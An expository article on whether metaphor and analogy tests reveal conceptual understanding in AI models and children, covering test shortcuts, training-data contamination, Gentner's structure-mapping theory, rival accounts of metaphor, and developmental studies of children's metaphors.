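# Metaphor and analogy as tests of conceptual understanding in language and vision models

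## What a test of metaphor or analogy is meant to show

A metaphor describes one thing as though it were another, and an analogy compares two things because their parts stand in the same relations. Suppose a small child watching a heavy shower hit the pavement says that the rain is hopping frogs. Most adults would credit the child with noticing something real, that the drops land and spring up again as frogs do. The child seems to have used an idea about animals to describe the weather. Psychologists and computer scientists use metaphors and analogies as tests because someone who can apply a concept to a new kind of thing presumably has the concept and not just the word for it. Researchers now give such tests to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which often do well, but it is harder to say what their good answers show.

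### Rival explanations of a good answer

The child's remark could have a less impressive explanation. The child may have noticed only a similar appearance, small wet shiny things all over the ground, without thinking about how they land and rebound. The child may be repeating a phrase from a picture book. Or the child may have used the wrong name, either because they didn't know a word like "splash" or because they really believed there were frogs on the pavement. Because the words are the same in every case, an adult would have to keep talking to the child to find out which it was, for instance by asking what the frogs do when the rain eases off.

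All of these explanations have counterparts in a machine. A language model that explains the sentence correctly might have worked out the relation between drops and ground. It might also have relied on the fact that rain, frogs, ponds and hopping often appear together in English prose, or have reproduced an explanation that somebody posted online. A model that takes images as well as text might mistake the splashes in a photograph of the shower for frogs.

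The frogs are the source of the metaphor, the thing it borrows from, and the rain is its target, the thing it describes. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, gives "vehicle" and "tenor" as alternative names, and divides the reader's work into spotting that an expression is metaphorical and saying what it means. Spotting demands less, because a word that clashes with its neighbours is a usable clue even for a reader who doesn't know what the metaphor means.

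Two things have surface similarity when they are alike in wording, appearance or isolated features, and relational similarity when their parts connect in similar ways, even if the parts themselves differ. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) illustrates the difference by comparing the atom to the solar system. A planet and an electron may both be round, but this surface similarity is of little use. The relational similarity is that a planet orbits the sun as an electron orbits the nucleus. Conceptual transfer is the further step of using relations known from the source to describe the target or draw inferences about it. For example, gravity holds the planets in their orbits, so some force presumably holds the electrons in theirs.

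A shortcut is a way to answer test items correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how BERT, an early language model, scored close to humans on a test of picking the statement that fits a short argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right statement. When they altered the items so that this cue no longer worked, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing. Metaphor tests also contain misleading cues. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could tell if one sentence follows from another when a metaphor affects the inference. Scores varied with sentence length and with the number of words the two sentences shared, which have little to do with understanding a metaphor.

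### What a model may have seen before

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It is hard to rule out because developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across enormous amounts of text. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), they then train the model on examples of instructions and suitable responses, and adjust it towards the outputs that human raters prefer. For a reasoning model, they add training in writing out intermediate steps before the answer. A vision-language model takes images as well as text, converts both into tokens, and answers in text.

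The first stage of training uses text from large parts of the web and whole collections of books, so a test designer cannot assume that any published item is new to the model. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that, besides an exact copy, the training text may contain a paraphrase of the item, the document it came from, or a later discussion of the test. Software that searches the training data for matching strings of words will miss a paraphrase. Another check relies on the order of the questions. If a model assigns a higher probability to the published order than to shuffled versions, it has seen that order before. This check detects training on the test file, but not on a blog post about half the questions.

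Training on reworded copies of test questions can raise a model's scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the whole post-training dataset of the model Olmo 3 for items that matched test questions in content but not in wording. They then trained models further on duplicates of this kind. Scores rose even on questions they had held back from the same test, by about as much as exact copies would have raised them, or more. Scores on related tests did not rise in the same way, and training on passages that merely resembled the questions brought no such gain. However, *Excess Separability* cites work by Magar and Schwartz in which models had stored test items without using them, so finding an item in the training data does not prove that it produced the answer.

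Fresh test items are harder to find for metaphor and analogy than for arithmetic. A designer can make new arithmetic problems by drawing digits at random, but good metaphors tend to come from literature and good analogies from textbooks, where somebody has usually explained them. School physics books, for example, spell out which part of the atom corresponds to which part of the solar system, so when a model produces the same mapping, however fluently, that is very weak evidence of transfer.

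### Performance and competence

Performance is the score a system gets on a test, and competence is the general ability that the score is supposed to reveal. Psychologists have long distinguished the two, and Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, show why with the example of one student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet the test's standard under ideal conditions, which avoids talk of knowledge.

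They complain that researchers watch for models that pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure, but overlook models that have the ability and fail because of some unrelated demand. In an experiment they describe, Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured directly which sentence each model treated as more probable. The direct measure often gave better results, so some of the wrong answers came from the added demand of judging grammar, not from insensitivity to grammar itself. Comparisons between people and models can also mislead when the two are tested under different conditions. In one comparison on deeply nested sentences, people beat the models, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts,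 the models did as well as the people or better.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on analogy-like puzzles overstated a model's grasp of the intended rules in one format and understated it in another. The study used 480 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few changed grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule as well as the answer. When the grids were written out as numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was about as accurate as people, but roughly 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the idea the designers had in mind. For people the figure was about 7%, though the researchers could not classify nearly a fifth of the human rules. When the grids were shown as images, o3 produced the right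 grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. Much stronger models have appeared since o3, but a higher score on the same puzzles would not by itself show which rules they had used.

### Three standards for understanding

Researchers could still disagree about whether a model understands a metaphor after it passes a test from which the designers have removed every shortcut they could think of. Mitchell and Krakauer report a 2022 survey that asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 who replied, 51% agreed and 49% did not. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) judge the dispute to be partly about words, and people who argue over machine understanding do often have different standards in mind.

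One standard for understanding is reliable behaviour across varied cases. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, trace it to Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use, and to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) offers a recent framework in this spirit, which users adapt to a subject by choosing the questions, answers and explanations. The standard requires more than a high score on one test. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements, and the other computes it from the formula *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance. On a particular test the table gets 83% right and the formula 76%, so judged by score alone, the table understands falling better.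 But only the formula can give an answer for times that are not in the table, so a standard that counts new cases favours the formula.

Other researchers judge understanding by a system's internal process. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities in the thing understood and supports reliable prediction. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that anyone deciding whether to trust a model on an unfamiliar case needs to know how it reaches its answers, because a model can have a good record while relying heavily on shortcuts. Their example is an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check for.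 The model suggested disturbed vision. It could have reached this answer directly, from words that often occur together in medical writing, or by first inferring the diagnosis, preeclampsia. The researchers found internal activity corresponding to preeclampsia on the path to the answer. When they suppressed it, the model's leading suggestion changed to loss of appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis.

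Evidence of this quality is rare. It requires access to a model's internals, so most such work covers small models and narrow tasks, as van Duijn and colleagues note. Researchers also disagree about what the right process would be. Mitchell and Krakauer tie human understanding to concepts, which they describe as mental models containing causal knowledge. They leave open whether a vast system of statistical correlations could serve the same purpose, and whether it would then still be fair to call it a "shortcut". Millière and Rathkopf go further and reject the requirement that a model use the human process. In their view, any general method of adding counts as competence at addition, however unlike ours, while a giant table of memorised sums does not.

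The remaining standard is a connection to experience. Harnad, and later Bender and Koller, held that symbols linked only to other symbols never acquire meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of "tickle", a word that people can connect to a sensation. Chen and colleagues separate two requirements that are easily confused, a suitable history of contact with the thing and a conscious feeling of it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants models one kind of understanding, which involves substantial abstraction and transfer, but denies them the embodied, experiential kind that people have.

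### What a single answer can settle

Metaphor and analogy look like good tests by any of these standards. Someone who judges understanding by behaviour can make an almost unlimited number of new items by pairing sources and targets that nobody is known to have paired before. For someone interested in process, many analogies join things that look nothing alike, so surface similarity should be of little use and the solver seems to need the relation. And if understanding depends on experience, a system without any should have trouble with the many metaphors that draw on the body, such as "warm friends" and "heavy hearts".

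Suppose a model correctly explains that the rain is hopping frogs because the drops bounce. This is only one case, and the behavioural standard concerns performance over many. The model could have used a relation, an association between words, a remembered explanation, or some combination of these. Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One internal route runs from Dallas to Texas to Austin, another runs directly from Dallas to Austin, and both contribute to the answer. A model may likewise explain a metaphor partly through a relation and partly through a shortcut. A correct explanation also doesn't settle whether understanding requires experience. People who have stood in the rain have written about it at length, and a model trained on their descriptions could give the right explanation either way.

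A test can show more if it uses sets of items on which the rival explanations predict different answers. For example, solvers given a comparison of rain to hopping frogs could also be asked whether snow could be hopping frogs. Snow settles where it lands, so a solver using the relation should reject the comparison, whereas remembering a line about rain wouldn't help a solver decide.

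## How analogies and metaphors are thought to work

Asking whether snow could be hopping frogs makes sense only if people can carry over how things move while ignoring what they look like. The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave the best-known account of how they do this in *Structure-Mapping* (1983).

### Relations before features

Gentner describes a situation as a set of objects and statements about them. An object is anything a person treats as a whole, whether a rabbit, a rabbit's ear or a herd of rabbits. An attribute is a statement about one object, such as "the sun is yellow". A relation links two or more objects, as in "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation links whole statements, as in "the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve".

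To interpret an analogy, people discard attributes and try to keep relations. For example, people who hear that the atom is like the solar system don't expect the nucleus to be yellow. But they don't keep every relation. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, and only the difference in mass carries over to the atom. Mass belongs to a connected system with force and motion (if the planet were the heavier body, the sun would revolve around it), while heat is not part of that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity.

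A mapping must also be consistent. Each object gets at most one partner, and if two relations match, the objects in them must match in the same order. In the atom analogy, this pairs the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus. According to Petersen and colleagues, Holyoak and Thagard treat one-to-one matching as a pressure that competes with similarity of meaning and the purpose of the analogy, rather than as a strict rule.

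In one of Gentner's early studies, people wrote down what comparisons such as "A cigarette is like a time bomb" meant to them, and judges classified each assertion as an attribute or a relation. The interpretations contained more relations than attributes, but the same people's descriptions of the objects did not. The analogies people rated most apt were those for which they had written the most relational information.

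Surface similarity still has a large effect on which comparisons come to mind, especially for young children. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue for something using an analogy, and had all seen a popular film that provided a good one. 70% used the film when the situation looked like it, compared with 30% when the two shared only relations.

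### The Structure-Mapping Engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) turned the theory into a program. A person gives it two descriptions, already broken down into objects, attributes and relations. In the main example, the first description is of water flowing through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is greater, and the second is of heat flowing along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube. The second description includes the temperature difference but doesn't give it as the cause of the flow.

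The program starts with local matches, pairing statements that use the same relation and then the things those statements are about. Many of these pairs conflict. Water matches heat because both flow, but if the program counts attributes, water also matches coffee because both are liquids with flat tops.

Next the program drops any match whose parts cannot themselves match, and records which of the remaining matches would pair one object with two others. It then forms consistent clusters, each containing a top-level match and everything beneath it, and merges compatible clusters into the largest mappings it can. The 1989 version built every possible mapping. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, in *Supplemental Material*, describe a later version that saves time by starting from the best cluster and adding whichever others fit. By default it keeps at most three mappings and discards any that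 score more than 20% below the best.

Scoring measures systematicity. Every match starts with a small score and adds to the scores of the matches inside it, so matches between objects in a deep, connected structure end up with high scores. In the example, the mapping from water to heat scores higher than the mapping from water to coffee.

Finally, the program produces candidate inferences. It copies source statements into the target if they connect to the mapping but have no counterpart there, replacing each source object with its match. Here it infers that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow. If a source object has no match, the program creates a placeholder for it.

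### Rain and frogs, worked through

We can apply the same steps to the child's remark. In the table, "hits (frogs, lawn)" means that the frogs hit the lawn, and square brackets enclose statements that a higher-order relation connects.

| Source: frogs on a lawn | Target: rain on a pavement |
|---|---|
| falls towards (frogs, lawn) | falls towards (drops, pavement) |
| hits (frogs, lawn) | hits (drops, pavement) |
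| springs up from (frogs, lawn) | springs up from (drops, pavement) |
| many at once on (frogs, lawn) | many at once on (drops, pavement) |
| then [hits, springs up from] | then [hits, springs up from] |
| then [springs up from, lands again on] | no counterpart yet |
| causes [pushes against (legs, lawn), springs up from] | no counterpart yet |

The first five rows match, and they all pair frogs with drops and the lawn with the pavement. The program would also try to pair the frogs' second "then" with the only "then" in the rain scene. That would require springing up to match hitting, so the program would drop the pair.

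In the later version of the program, a match scores its starting value plus eight times the total score of the matches that contain it. This example leaves out attributes and uses a starting value of 1, since only relative sizes matter. No larger match contains the match between the two "falling" relations, so it scores 1. The match between the two "hitting" relations is contained in the "then" match, so it scores 1 + 8 × 1 = 9, as does the match for "springing up". The pairing of frogs with drops appears in all four simple relations and scores 1 + 8 × (1 + 9 + 9 + 1) = 161. If the rain scene listed the same four relations without the "then" that connects two of them, the pairing would score only 1 + 8 × 4 = 33. Pairing frogs with snow, which falls and hits the pavement in large numbers but doesn't spring up, would score 25.

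The last two rows of the table give the candidate inferences. The first is that the drops land again after springing up, as frogs do. This is true, since splashes come down a little way off, which is why a heavy shower wets people's ankles. The second is that something in the rain corresponds to legs and pushes against the pavement, causing the drops to spring up. This inference must be rejected because a splash gets its energy from the drop's fall.

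Structure alone doesn't separate the good inference from the bad one. Both connect to the mapping, and the bad one is causal, a kind of connection that systematicity generally favours. Gentner's 2025 account therefore includes an evaluation stage, in which people reject inferences that contradict what they know about the target. The program would infer that snowflakes spring up after they hit the ground, but anyone who has seen snow would reject this at the evaluation stage. A test can use both kinds of inference. A solver who gives the rain legs has mapped without checking, and one who won't infer anything about where the splashes land may not have transferred anything.

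A comparison by features gives a very different result. In Tversky's model, which Gentner uses as a contrast, similarity rises with the features two things share and falls with those that only one of them has. With equal weights,

similarity = shared features − features of the source only − features of the target only.

Suppose frogs are listed as small, wet, shiny, green, living and legged, and raindrops as small, wet, shiny, transparent and liquid. They share three features, frogs have three others, and raindrops have two others. Subtracting the unshared features from the shared ones gives a score of 3 − 3 − 2 = −2. Wet snowflakes, if listed as small, wet, shiny, white and frozen, also score −2 when compared with frogs. Raindrops and dewdrops could share all five features and score 5, although dew lies still. Adding "bounces" to the lists for frogs and raindrops would make rain score higher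 than snow, but the lists still wouldn't include what bounces off what, or that the lawn corresponds to the pavement.

The structural version has its own weakness, because the person who wrote the table had already found much of the similarity. By default, the program matches relations only if they are identical. If the table had said "hops" for the frogs and "splashes" for the rain, the program would have found no match there. Yet most of the cleverness in the child's remark was in seeing that a hop and a splash are alike. Petersen and colleagues describe proposals for how people revise their descriptions to improve a match, for instance by breaking a relation into parts and keeping only the relevant ones. Some rival programs, such as Mitchell and Hofstadter's Copycat for puzzles about strings of letters, build their descriptions as they go.

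### Four accounts of metaphor

Gentner thinks that many metaphors, perhaps most, are analogies. If so, structure mapping explains them too. When the poet A. E. Housman said that he could no more define poetry than a terrier can define a rat, he was comparing two relations, poet to poetry and terrier to rat. But Gentner allows that some metaphors mainly transfer an attribute, as when someone calls a tall woman a giraffe. This view of metaphor is the comparison account, on which the hearer lines up source and target to find what they have in common.

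Glucksberg and Keysar proposed instead that a metaphor puts its target in a category. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, illustrate this class-inclusion account with "My lawyer is a shark". Here "shark" names a category made up for the occasion, roughly vicious and aggressive beings, and the lawyer inherits only the relevant properties, which don't include having fins. The account explains why metaphors are hard to reverse. Ichien and Holyoak (2026) note in *Beyond Analogy* that people prefer "My job is a jail" to "A jail is my job". Comparison alone does not obviously explain this preference.

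Lakoff and Johnson's conceptual metaphor theory is about whole families of expressions. People who think of life as a journey can say, and easily understand, that a job is a dead end. On this view, the link between the two domains already exists in the hearer's mind and usually lets people think about something abstract in terms of something concrete. The evidence that metaphors run in that direction is mixed. Ichien and Holyoak cite work by Winter and Srinivasan on words that gain new senses through metaphor, in which word frequency predicted the direction of change better than concreteness did. The theory also does little to explain the metaphor linking frogs and rain, since both are equally concrete.

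Bowdle and Gentner (2005), in *The career of metaphor*, combine the first two accounts. They argue that people understand a novel metaphor by comparison and shift towards categorisation as it becomes conventional, and they report three experiments in support. *Metaphor Comprehension* illustrates the same view with the example "Science is a glacier". "Glacier" has no established figurative sense, so a hearer must align science with an actual body of ice. If people kept using the word this way, it might come to mean anything that progresses slowly but steadily, and later hearers could simply recall that meaning.

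The sharpest disagreement is over novel metaphors. Glucksberg and Haught argued that people understand some of them as category statements from the start, such as "A billboard is an advertising wart", where the word "advertising" rules out a literal wart. If they are right, a correct reading of a new metaphor doesn't prove that the reader aligned two systems of relations. A correct reading of a conventional metaphor is even weaker evidence, because on the career account people can understand those without alignment. A language model that explains "My lawyer is a shark" may have learned only the figurative meaning of "shark" that a dictionary would list.

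### Whether there is a meaning to recover

In *What Metaphors Mean* (1978), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that the words of a metaphor mean only what they literally mean. He objected to the assumption, easy to make under any of these accounts, that a metaphor also carries a special meaning for the hearer to extract. On this view, "Rain is hopping frogs" is a false statement about rain, and its value lies in what it makes people notice. A joke or a photograph can also make people notice things without containing a coded message that describes them.

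One of Davidson's reasons is that paraphrases of a good metaphor have no clear end. Someone could mention the rebound, then the crowding, then the restlessness of the whole scene, and no single item would complete the meaning. Another reason is that when a metaphor acquires a second meaning, it is dead and the word has become ambiguous. The main difficulty for Davidson is that people use metaphors to make claims and argue about them. A colleague who answers "My job is a jail" with "You can leave whenever you like" seems to be disputing something other than the literal sentence. Davidson's defenders can reply that the dispute is about what the speaker wanted others to notice.

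If Davidson is right, a test that marks one paraphrase as *the* meaning of a metaphor has a faulty answer key. The test could still measure how often a model's reading agrees with the readings people give, but agreement wouldn't show that the model had recovered a hidden message. A test could also still ask whether raindrops rebound as frogs do, whether the comparison also suits snow, and which conclusions about rain would be false, because the answers depend on facts about frogs and weather, whatever the sentence means.

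### Valid analogies that make poor metaphors

Until recently, nobody had directly compared how people handle metaphors and analogies built from the same parts. Ichien and Holyoak did so using a method from Aristotle, which turns an analogy of the form "A is to B as C is to D" into a metaphor of the form "A is the C of B". For example, "old age is to life as evening is to day" becomes "old age is the evening of life". Reordering the four terms can keep the analogy valid, and each valid order yields a different metaphor. One of these, "life is the day of old age", makes very little sense even though its relations are correct.

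Ichien and Holyoak started from 20 analogies and made four valid versions and one invalid version of each, both as analogies and as metaphors. In the first experiment, 202 people rated the results on a scale from −3 (terrible) to +3 (excellent). Valid analogies averaged 2.10 and invalid ones 0.31, while valid metaphors averaged 1.56 and invalid ones 0.34. Validity therefore mattered for both, but less for metaphors. Valid metaphors scored lower than valid analogies because particular orderings were rated poorly. The best-rated metaphor from each set did as well as its matching analogy.

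In a second set of experiments, 299 people arranged sets of four shuffled words into analogies or metaphors. Random arrangement would give a valid result one time in six. People produced valid analogies 69–83% of the time, depending on the version of the task, and valid metaphors 58–64% of the time. They used the four valid orders of an analogy fairly evenly but favored particular orders for metaphors. For example, "Amnesia is an eraser of memory" works, but "A pencil is the memory of an eraser", from the same analogy, makes little sense.

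Ichien and Holyoak conclude that a valid analogy is necessary but not sufficient for a good metaphor of this form. Their evidence supports "not sufficient" well, but "necessary" is a little strong. Invalid metaphors were much worse than valid ones, but people still rated them around the middle of the scale and produced quite a lot of them. A metaphor's quality also seems to depend on how general its terms are. People favoured metaphors that described a specific thing (amnesia) through a broader domain (memory) and a more general source (an eraser). The production experiments support this better than the ratings do, because in the ratings the effect of generality did not differ reliably between metaphors and analogies. The findings cover only one sentence pattern in English, and Ichien and Holyoak point out that metaphors carried by a verb, such as "The flowers purred in the sunlight", may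 depend much less on analogical reasoning.

Success at one task therefore doesn't imply success at the other. In a third experiment, 300 people chose the missing last word of expressions such as "a polygraph is a thermometer of ____" (the answer is "honesty"). They got 76% of the analogies right and 68% of the metaphors, although the analogies had the advantage of stating all the other terms. The correlation between a person's scores on the two was 0.47, which is substantial but still allows for many people who are good at only one. Ichien and Holyoak cite studies in which autistic people did worse than others at understanding metaphors but as well or better on non-verbal analogies. They also cite studies in which healthy older adults did worse than younger ones on analogies but as well or better on metaphors, where a large vocabulary helps. Language models are trained on far more text than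 any older adult has read, so a good score on metaphors is weak evidence that they can map relations. A model that completes analogies perfectly might still accept "a pencil is the memory of an eraser" as a sound metaphor.

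## What children's metaphors show about their concepts

Young children produce metaphors of their own but seem not to understand some that they hear. Gentner (1990), in *Metaphor as Structure Mapping*, gives examples of both. A 15-month-old girl used "moon" for half a grapefruit and for a hangnail, and a two-year-old boy said that a crescent moon was "bent, like a banana". Yet when researchers asked a four-year-old whether a person can be sweet, the child answered, "Not unless he was made out of chocolate". In early experiments, children couldn't explain "the prison guard was a hard rock" until they were 14.

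These findings probably exaggerate the gap between when children make metaphors and when they understand them, which at face value is more than ten years. The early remarks are somewhat less impressive than they sound, and the early tests were somewhat too hard.

### Metaphors, mistakes and games

A child who calls a carpet "grass" may simply not know the word "carpet". Psychologists call this overextension, using a known word for something the child can't yet name. To rule this out, the psychologist Ellen Winner proposed in 1979 looking for evidence that the child already knew the usual name. A child who said "carpet" last week and says "grass" today probably still knows the word "carpet". The 15-month-old's use of "moon" for a hangnail fails this test, because hardly any child of that age knows the word "hangnail".

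A child who knows an object's right name may still be pretending when she calls it something else. One 18-month-old wiggled a toy car up her mother's arm and called it a snake. She may have noticed that the car was moving like a snake, or she may have been pretending it was one, as children pretend a block is a telephone.

Gaskins, Falcone and Rundblad (2023), in *A usage-based approach to metaphor identification and analysis in child speech*, turned these distinctions into a procedure for coding transcripts. The coder picks out words that seem to have an unusual meaning in context and looks up their basic meanings in a dictionary. A word is a candidate metaphor if the two meanings differ enough and some similarity links them. The coder then removes overextensions, pretence, and forms such as "gonna", whose pronunciation hides the link to the original word.

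Gaskins and colleagues recognise overextensions by considering how different the two things are. A child who calls a meerkat a monkey has probably confused two similar animals, but a tall person and a giraffe are too different to confuse. They recognise pretence by asking whether the word has its basic meaning within the game. A child who says "Do you like me, hoover?" is pretending that the hoover can like people, so "like" has its basic meaning. But a child who tells a toy bunny to "watch out" is using "watch" to mean paying attention, which is not its basic meaning, so this counts as metaphor even within the game.

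The rule about distance works well for meerkats but less well for carpets. A carpet and a lawn are quite different things, but a child could still call one by the other's name because they don't know the right word, so a coder also needs Winner's evidence about vocabulary.

Gaskins and colleagues tried the method on 179 hours of recordings of an English girl, Eleanor, between the ages of two and just over three. They found 3,281 metaphors in her speech. After they removed those she had repeated from an adult's last ten turns, and her own repetitions of these, 2,784 were left. This count may overstate how much conceptual transfer took place, because the most common metaphors included "There you go" and "Come on", which a child can learn as whole phrases without thinking about motion. A child may also learn "honey" as a term of affection before learning that it is a food. Gaskins and colleagues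 accept that recordings of speech are weak evidence of whether a child connects the two meanings, so finding out requires testing the child.

### How the format changed the verdict

Early tests often asked children to explain a metaphor in words, which requires them to understand it, find a paraphrase and realise that the adult wants one. In 1984 Vosniadou, Ortony and colleagues instead told preschool and primary-school children a story that ended with a metaphorical sentence, and had them act out what happened with toys. One such sentence, "Billy was a squirrel burying the nuts", described a boy hiding cookies. *Metaphor comprehension in preschool children* (Starr, Petersen and Sridhar, 2025) cites this work as evidence that children can act out such sentences correctly by age five.

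A child who acts out the ending of a story correctly may have guessed it from the story without using the metaphor. The researchers therefore compared endings that the story made more or less probable. Vosniadou reports that expectations from the context can help or hinder, depending on whether they agree with the metaphor's meaning, and that they matter less as children's background knowledge grows. A correct performance is therefore better evidence that the child understood the metaphor when the story suggests a different ending than when it gives the ending away.

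Choosing between two objects is even easier. In a 2020 experiment by Pouscoulous and Tomasello, which Starr and colleagues took as their model, three-year-olds were asked for "the dog with the brown shoes" and picked the toy dog with brown feet. They could have done this by comparing feet with shoes, but knowing that shoes go on feet might have been enough to make them look at the dog's feet.

Starr and colleagues used pairs of pictures to test 272 children on metaphors. Some metaphors concerned visible features, such as "the cup with a sweater" for a cup in a cardboard sleeve. Others crossed from one domain or sense to another, such as "a girl who is feeling down" or "a dress that is loud". Afterwards the children answered a literal question about each key word, for instance by choosing between a sweater and a T-shirt. A child guessing at random would get half the questions right.

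| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Children analysed | 123, aged 2½ to 4 | 149, aged 3½ to 4½ |
| Correct on object metaphors | 75% | 83% |
| Correct on abstract metaphors | 62% | 80% |

Children beat chance on both kinds of metaphor in both studies, but the improvement on abstract metaphors in the second study has several possible causes. Starr and colleagues tested slightly older children, replaced questions that children had done poorly on, and counted a metaphor only if the child had got the literal question right. Replacing the hardest questions would tend to raise the average regardless of how much the children understood. "Feeling down" is also an established expression, so some children may already have known what it meant.

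The literal questions affect how both studies should be interpreted. In the first, more than half of the children under three and a half did too badly on the vocabulary or attention questions to be included, so the results don't describe typical children of that age. In the second, only 36% of children chose correctly when asked which wave was "weaker", but children scored only 52% on the literal question for the same word, which is close to guessing. Many of them probably didn't know the word, and without the literal question their failure would have looked like trouble with metaphor.

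Some children may also fail to understand metaphors because young children tend to assume that each thing has one name and may resist a second. Starr and colleagues describe an experiment by Rubio-Fernández and Grassmann in which three- and four-year-olds had to find "the train with a hat". The children did better when the "hat" was a plain block than when it was a toy dog, which already had a name. Starr and colleagues expected bilingual children, who are used to having two names for things, to do better than other children on metaphors, but found no reliable difference.

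The format does not explain the whole drop in age from 14 to three, because the prison guard metaphor is about a person's character, which is harder for a child than the colour of a dog's feet. Özçalışkan's work on expressions such as "time flew by" is better evidence that understanding comes before explanation, because the subject stayed the same. Three-year-olds were guessing, four-year-olds understood the expressions, and five-year-olds could also explain the ideas involved.

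### The relational shift

Gentner proposed that children can understand metaphors based on shared attributes before those based on shared relations, a change she called the relational shift. In her first experiment she gave 24 new metaphors to ten children aged five or six, ten aged nine or ten, and ten college students. Eight were based on appearance ("Pancakes are nickels"), eight on relations ("A tire is a shoe") and eight on both ("Plant stems are drinking straws"). Children who answered literally got a second try, with the metaphor reworded using "is like a". Judges who didn't know the participants' ages then rated how much each interpretation was about attributes and how much it was about relations.

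Older participants gave more relational interpretations, but the use of attributes didn't change with age. The comparison of stems to drinking straws is the most informative because people can interpret it through attributes (both are long and thin) or relations (both carry liquid up to something that needs it). Nine-year-olds and adults favoured the relational interpretation. The youngest children showed no reliable preference, but there were only ten of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference. In a second experiment, participants chose between a relational and an attributional interpretation, and older participants again chose the relational one more often.

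Psychologists disagree about what causes the shift. Gentner and Rattermann have argued that children lack knowledge of the relevant relations, so the shift comes at different ages for different topics. Another view, associated with Halford, is that young children cannot hold enough related items in mind at once, and that this capacity grows as they mature. Gentner chose familiar objects to reduce differences in knowledge, and the age difference remained. However, a five-year-old can recognise a tyre without having thought about what it does between a car and the road.

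More recent results favour the knowledge view, though not decisively. Starr and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhu and others in which children as young as three understood metaphors about what things are for, such as "pools are bowls" (both hold liquid). This shows that three-year-olds can use a relation they know well, but the relation is so simple that it puts little strain on capacity. Zhu, Goddu and Gopnik (2021), in *Providing explanations shifts preschoolers’ metaphor preferences*, found that explanations changed preschoolers' preferences between metaphors about function, such as "Eyes are windows", and metaphors about appearance. A fixed limit on capacity would not by itself predict that. To separate the two views properly, an experiment would need relations that children know well but that involve many parts.

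Children's everyday speech also seems to be connected with their later ability to use relations. In *Children's Early Spontaneous Comparisons Predict Later Analogical Reasoning Skills* (2023), Silvey, Gentner and colleagues followed 42 children in the Chicago area, recording each at home for 90 minutes every four months from 14 to 58 months of age. They counted specific comparisons, which state how things are alike or different ("red like the tomato"), separately from global ones ("I have dolls just like yours"). When the children were about 11, they took tests of verbal analogies and of patterns in geometric figures.

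Children who had made more specific comparisons did better on both tests. The comparisons accounted for about a quarter of the variation in verbal scores and a fifth of the variation in scores on the figures. Global comparisons and the total amount a child said did not predict the scores. The link with specific comparisons remained when Silvey and colleagues allowed for family income and education, but they note that something they didn't measure, such as time spent reading books or playing with blocks, could have encouraged both early comparisons and later reasoning.

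Most of these comparisons were not metaphors. About three quarters were between things of the same broad kind, such as two toys, and many concerned size or colour. No child made any before 26 months, although other children had already produced the moon and snake metaphors by that age. The researchers looked for comparisons marked by words such as "like", "same" or "bigger", so a child who called a car a snake without using such a word would probably not have counted. The study therefore supports a link between early comparison and later analogy, but doesn't show that a toddler's striking metaphor is an early sign of relational thinking.

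### Four checks on the child who calls rain frogs

These studies suggest what an adult could ask before crediting the child with having carried an idea from frogs to rain.

| Check | Possible question | What failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the literal words | "What is that falling from the sky?" | The child lacked a word, or really saw frogs |
| Rejection of bad alternatives | "Is it hopping frogs or sleeping frogs?" | Any mention of frogs would have done |
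| Extension to new cases | "Which is more like hopping frogs, popcorn in a hot pan or peas on a plate?" | The child was repeating a phrase, or going by looks |
| Sensible inferences | "Where do the drops go after they land? Will they croak?" | The child had not worked out what carries over |

The peas are included because they are small and green, like frogs, while popcorn looks nothing like a frog but jumps. A child who picks the popcorn probably chose it for its movement. A yes to the question about croaking is harder to interpret, because the child may be playing. But a child who pretends that the drops are frogs, and has them land and jump again in the right places, is still transferring the relation.

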